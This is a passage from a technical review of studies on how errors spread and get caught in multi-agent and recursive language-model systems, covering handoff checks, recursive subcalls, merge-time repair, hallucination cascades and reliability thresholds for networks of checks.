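| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most at the first handoff, where raw figures became percentages and ratios. Some of the decline may simply be due to agents dropping errors from their text, because the detection rates are shares of all 346 errors at every stage, including the dropped ones. In a later run with Gemini agents and no checks, about 39% of the false figures were missing from the final report. Singh and Pawar report that 23.7% of the errors survived without either check detecting them, but agents may have dropped some of these from the text.

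GPT-4o could judge only whether a figure looked plausible. Four other models did the same job on the Researcher's output and caught from 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) to 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors. Depending on the model, they caught 71–98% of the false percentages but only 49–86% of the false dollar amounts, because a cost that is 13% too high can still look normal for a company like Boeing.

### Checking at every handoff

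Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the pipeline to find out where a check helps most, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents. One version had no checks, one checked the finished report, and one checked the text at all three handoffs. The check was a program that compared numbers with the source data and made no model calls. At a handoff, it marked false figures and passed a correction to the next agent.

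| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures left in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a system verifies matters more than whether it does. But their check at the end could only report errors, so it could not reduce the number of false figures. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% must be due to chance, and the difference in quality between those two versions presumably is too. A fair test of timing would let the final check send the report back for correction. In the first experiment, the program still detected 67.1% of the errors in the final text, so such a check might have removed many of them.

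The comparison between no checks and checks at every handoff is sound, and the effect is large. Only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct value, but in 87 cases the next agent dropped the false figure without adding the correct one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower quality rating.

They recommend placing the first check at the first handoff, where the program caught 75.4% of the planted errors, compared with 10.7% at the last. These are again percentages of all planted errors, including those no longer in the text. The last column of the table gives the percentage caught among the false figures that were still in the text.

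| Handoff | False figures still present | Caught, share of all | Caught, share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst to Writer | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

So the program was nearly as good at the second handoff as at the first, and had few errors left to find at the third. The first check also achieved less than you would expect from its detection rate, because 70.2% of the false figures still appeared in the Analyst's text. The largest drop came after the second check. Nobody ran the pipeline with only the first check, so its effect alone is unclear.

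Singh and Pawar also model the pipeline by multiplying the shares of false figures that escape each check, 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893. If the checks missed errors independently, 10.6% would escape all three. The actual share was 23.1%, because the second and third checks caught almost nothing that the first had missed. The share that reached the final reports was lower than that only because agents dropped some of the figures that no check had caught.

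The experiment is good evidence for early checks by a program that can see the source. It doesn't show that another model call would correct errors as well as such a program does. The Reviewer was the only model assigned to check the work. In the pipeline without other checks, the share of false figures fell only from 65.9% before its review to 60.7% after. A model reviewer with access to the filings might do better, but the study did not include one.

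### Models that call themselves

A pipeline has a fixed sequence of calls, whereas in a Recursive Language Model, the model decides how to divide the work and calls itself, or a smaller model, on the parts. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, designed this method for inputs too long for a model to read reliably, or at all.

The software stores the input as a variable in a Python session. It gives the model the input's length and instructions for accessing it, and the model writes code to inspect the input, split it and send the pieces to subcalls. Suppose the task is to find the most common type of question in a list of thousands. The model can write a loop that uses a subcall to label each question, then count the labels with ordinary code. The labels stay in the Python session, and the model receives only a shortened version of whatever its code prints.

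The maximum depth limits the recursion. At depth 0, the model can run code but not make subcalls. At depth 1, the subcalls are ordinary model calls, and at depth 2, each subcall gets its own Python session and can make subcalls too. The table shows scores on OOLONG, a benchmark of labeling and counting tasks like the one above, and on a harder version that asks about pairs of entries. GPT-5's subcalls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

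| Setup | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Extra depth helped GPT-5, especially on the pairs task, but a second level of recursion nearly halved Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code that did not run, and at greater depths its subcalls had to write code too. But on a test of research questions over 1,000 documents, the second level raised Qwen3-Coder's score from 44.7 to 68.0.

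*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the study with two other open models and also found that a second level of recursion reduced accuracy. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 42.1% at depth 1 to 33.7% at depth 2, and Kimi K2 fell from 60% to 55%. Kimi K2 did best without recursion, at 86.6%, probably because these inputs were short enough for it to read directly. DeepSeek scored 0% without recursion, but only because it wrote long explanations instead of answers in the required format.

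Wang ran each condition once on 20 tasks, so the drops at depth 2 amount to one or two tasks each. The increase in running time is clearer. On a simple search for a number hidden in a text, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds alone, 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2, while its accuracy fell from 100% to 85% and then 70%. In one depth-2 run, DeepSeek was asked to find the "magic numbers" in the text but listed those of nuclear physics, such as 2, 8 and 20. In other runs, models returned a line of code instead of the answer the code would have printed, or spent more than 12 minutes writing unrequested steps.

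Many of these failures are problems with code or formatting rather than false answers passed from one call to another, so they should be easier to fix. Python reports a syntax error at once, which gives the model external feedback. Qwen3-Coder's successful runs also contained such errors, so it evidently recovered from some of them. But a subcall that mislabels a question produces no error message.

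Dividing a task poorly also hurts performance. On a smaller version of the LongCoT benchmark, recursion raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. They also found that models often recovered from a bad first division, although the first attempt still affected the result.

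### Hiding the working from the parent call

A subcall usually returns its answer without its working, and researchers disagree about whether this limits the spread of errors or hides them. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) argue in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that it limits their spread. They acknowledge that a mistake in a subtask can affect the final answer, but point out that the same is true of a mistake in one long chain of reasoning. With recursion, though, the software deletes the subtask's false starts and intermediate errors when the subtask returns, so they can't mislead the parent call or its other subcalls. The evidence of self-conditioning supports this argument.

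Yang and colleagues trained a small model to judge positions in Go on a 4×4 board by searching through possible moves. A recursive version made a subcall for each position, which returned only "Win" or "Lose", while another version wrote the whole search as one text. They gave the right verdict about equally often, the recursive version in 99.2% of cases and the other in 96.9%. When the researchers counted only verdicts that came from a valid search, the recursive version scored 96.9% and the other 81.6%. The recursive version never had more than 54 tokens in context at once, while the other had up to 16,356. Its advantage could come from isolating errors or from having less text to read.

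The argument against hiding a recursive call's working is that the parent call can't inspect it. About 2% of the recursive model's verdicts were right but came from an invalid search, and a parent call that receives only "Win" can't distinguish these from sound ones. It also can't detect a wrong "Win" unless the verdict conflicts with other information it has.

In their other experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Each call fixes the value of one more variable, then uses a subcall to determine whether the remaining variables can be set to satisfy the formula. If the subcall wrongly returns "No", the parent call abandons a branch that contains a solution. If it wrongly returns "Yes", that answer passes up unchecked through every call above it. The model answered 98% of easy problems correctly but only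 64% of hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. The hard problems had more clauses than any in its training.

A subcall that answers "Yes" could also return the values it found, and the parent could then check them against every clause. In general, "No" has no such short proof, so checking it may take as long as repeating the search. Returning checkable evidence with the answer would let the parent detect some errors while keeping most of the benefit of a short context, but it wouldn't help with answers that are as hard to check as to find. Returning the full working instead could pass on errors that the answer no longer contains, like those in the silent recoveries of the distilled R1 models.

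Yang and colleagues also prove that recursion can, in principle, solve problems that would otherwise need an exponentially longer context. The recursion may have to be exponentially deep. The proof assumes a network that carries out every step exactly, so it does not show how errors build up in real models.

### Repair when the parts are combined

A parent call can sometimes repair a subcall's wrong answer without receiving the subcall's reasoning. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B split problems into parts, solved the parts and merged the results. The merging call received the parent problem, the parts and their answers, and its prompt allowed it to fix any mistakes it found.

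Some parts depended on the answers to others and had to refer to them. If the model wrote a reference incorrectly, the program did not recognize it, and a subcall could receive an instruction like "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it. The merging call also had the original problem, so it could detect that this part was faulty. In the cases Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues observed, the model then ignored the parts and tried to solve the whole problem directly, sometimes successfully. Less obvious errors often passed through the merging step to the final answer.

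Their formula for the accuracy of the method does not include repair. If a problem has two parts, it is

accuracy = (chance of a good split) × (chance of a good merge) × (accuracy on part 1) × (accuracy on part 2)

If a model splits a problem correctly 98% of the time, solves each of the two parts correctly 90% of the time, and merges the answers correctly 95% of the time, its overall accuracy is about 75%. Splitting is then worthwhile if the model would solve the whole problem directly 70% of the time, but not if it would do so 80% of the time. If the merging call also repaired half of the cases in which a part was wrong, accuracy would rise to about 84%.

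A merging call that repairs errors by solving the whole problem again works best on problems that the model hardly needed to split. Near the top of a large tree, the problem is usually too big for one call, which is why the model split it, and the wrong parts may make a direct attempt harder. It is more likely to help near the bottom of the tree, or if it can identify the faulty part and send only that part back.

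The results confirm that splitting helps only on larger problems. One task was to join a particular letter from every word in a list. When the prompt contained examples from other kinds of task, splitting began to outperform ordinary step-by-step reasoning that used comparable computation at somewhere between 10 and 20 words. When the task was to replace each word with its length and reverse the list, splitting moved ahead at between five and seven words.

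### Measuring whether a call reduces errors

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tested whether later calls in a chain of models correct earlier errors. They ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split each answer into single claims and gave the answer a hallucination score, based partly on how closely the claims resembled reference facts and partly on a language model's judgment. Their amplification factor is the last answer's score divided by the first one's.

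In chains of three, the score fell 35.6%, from 0.422 to 0.272, so the chains appear to have removed about a third of the errors. In chains of two, it fell 16.3%. But factual accuracy, a separate measure, also fell slightly in the longer chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. If the error rate is one minus accuracy, it rose by about 10%.

Jamshidi and colleagues explain the conflict by tracing individual claims from one answer to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of the claims and made another 19.4% less wrong, but it made 7.3% worse, deleted 11.4%, and introduced errors into or needlessly removed a further 3.8% that had been right. Deleting a doubtful claim lowers the hallucination score even if nothing correct replaces it. A single model with access to retrieved documents had a higher hallucination score than the chain (0.352) but the highest accuracy of the methods compared (0.815).

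The factor of 0.644 also reflects both a later position and a different model. The published averages show that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main experiment and Llama 3 70B always came third. In a separate test of different orders, the final score was 0.263 to 0.271 when Llama came last and 0.326 to 0.338 when GPT-5.3 did. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it came first, so moving it to last lowered its score by about a fifth. This suggests that seeing earlier answers helps, but less than the factor of 0.644 implies.

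Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured each agent's response directly. They ran the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and had another model score how much each agent's input and output had changed. Their model, REPA, estimates a response for each agent:

change in output = M × change in input

M is a table of numbers because the researchers score four kinds of error, and an agent may turn one kind into another. With only one kind, M would be a single number. An agent that halves the change would have M = 0.5, and two such agents in a row would reduce the change to a quarter. If an agent reads the outputs of several others, REPA adds up their contributions. It can therefore use measurements of a system's parts to predict how strongly the whole system will react to an error.

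The researchers tested this with three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents, including chains, votes and debates. The rank correlation between REPA's predictions and the measured reactions averaged 0.84 across test conditions, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Predicting the final change directly from the planted error gave 0.47. REPA predicted the size of reactions less accurately than their ranking, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct method.

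REPA also helped with repairs. Yu and colleagues disabled selected agents' functions, which lowered accuracy to about 17%, and then restored one agent's original instructions. When they used REPA to choose that agent, accuracy rose to about 31%, close to the intact systems' 32%. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most worked less well, because that agent may only be passing on an earlier agent's fault.

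But REPA estimates only how much of an existing error passes through an agent, not how often the agent damages correct input. It compares two runs of the same system, so an error that the agent makes in both runs cancels out. An agent with a low M could still be unreliable if it introduces many errors of its own.

The loss of accuracy also depended on how many agents read the error. When every agent read the same false information, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points across the six arrangements, depending on the model. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent read it. Agents that share a false source make correlated errors, so comparing their answers helps little. Singh and Pawar changed only one agent's output, but their pipeline had the same weakness because the later agents had no other source.

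### A threshold for networks of checks

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) took a more theoretical approach in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, borrowing a method from the codes that protect data against transmission errors. In their model, a task consists of many linked claims, such as "step 3 of this proof is valid", and each check tests a few of them together. Some results are missing at first because an agent gave no verdict, a check timed out or a message got lost. They studied whether the available results are enough to work out the rest.

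One example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic error in step 3. Suppose step 3 has no verdict, but a check shows that steps 1 to 3 are inconsistent. If steps 1 and 2 are known to be right, step 3 must be wrong. If step 2 also has no verdict, the failed check doesn't show which of the two is wrong. A passed check is more informative, because it confirms all the steps it covers at once.

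Density evolution tracks the share of missing results from round to round. The formula is simplest for the parity checks used in data transmission, which report only whether the number of true claims is odd or even. Suppose each claim belongs to three checks, each check covers six claims, and a share m of the claims is missing at the start. If x is the chance that a claim passes no result to a given check, then in the next round

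new x = m × (1 − (1 − x)^5)^2

A check can fill in a missing claim only if the other five claims it covers are known, which happens with probability (1 − x)^5. The claim stays missing if it was missing at the start and neither of its other two checks can fill it in.

Repeating this calculation shows a sharp threshold at about m = 0.43. If 42% of the claims are missing at the start, the checks eventually recover nearly all of them in a very large network. If 45% are missing, about 32% stay missing no matter how many rounds follow. A small improvement in the agents can therefore make a large difference near the threshold but very little elsewhere.

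Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik extend this analysis to other kinds of logical check and prove that these also have a recovery threshold. The threshold depends separately on how often agents give no verdict, how often checks fail to run and how often messages get lost, so a designer can calculate which of these is most worth improving. In small networks, some groups of claims can remain unresolved even below the threshold, because every check that could settle one claim depends on another in the same group. Adding checks that link the group to claims outside it can solve this.

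This threshold concerns how often agents give no result, whereas the one in Christiano's reliability amplification concerns how often they are wrong. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik assume that every result that arrives is correct, which is nearly true of results checked by Lean but not of those checked by a model. They leave confident errors and correlated failures to future work.

A wrong verdict can do more harm in such a network than a missing one. If a checker wrongly approved step 3 of the proof and the verdict on step 2 was missing, the failed check on steps 1 to 3 would imply that step 2 is wrong, although it is correct. Other checks would then treat that conclusion as fact, much as the Analyst did with the false figure for Boeing's costs.
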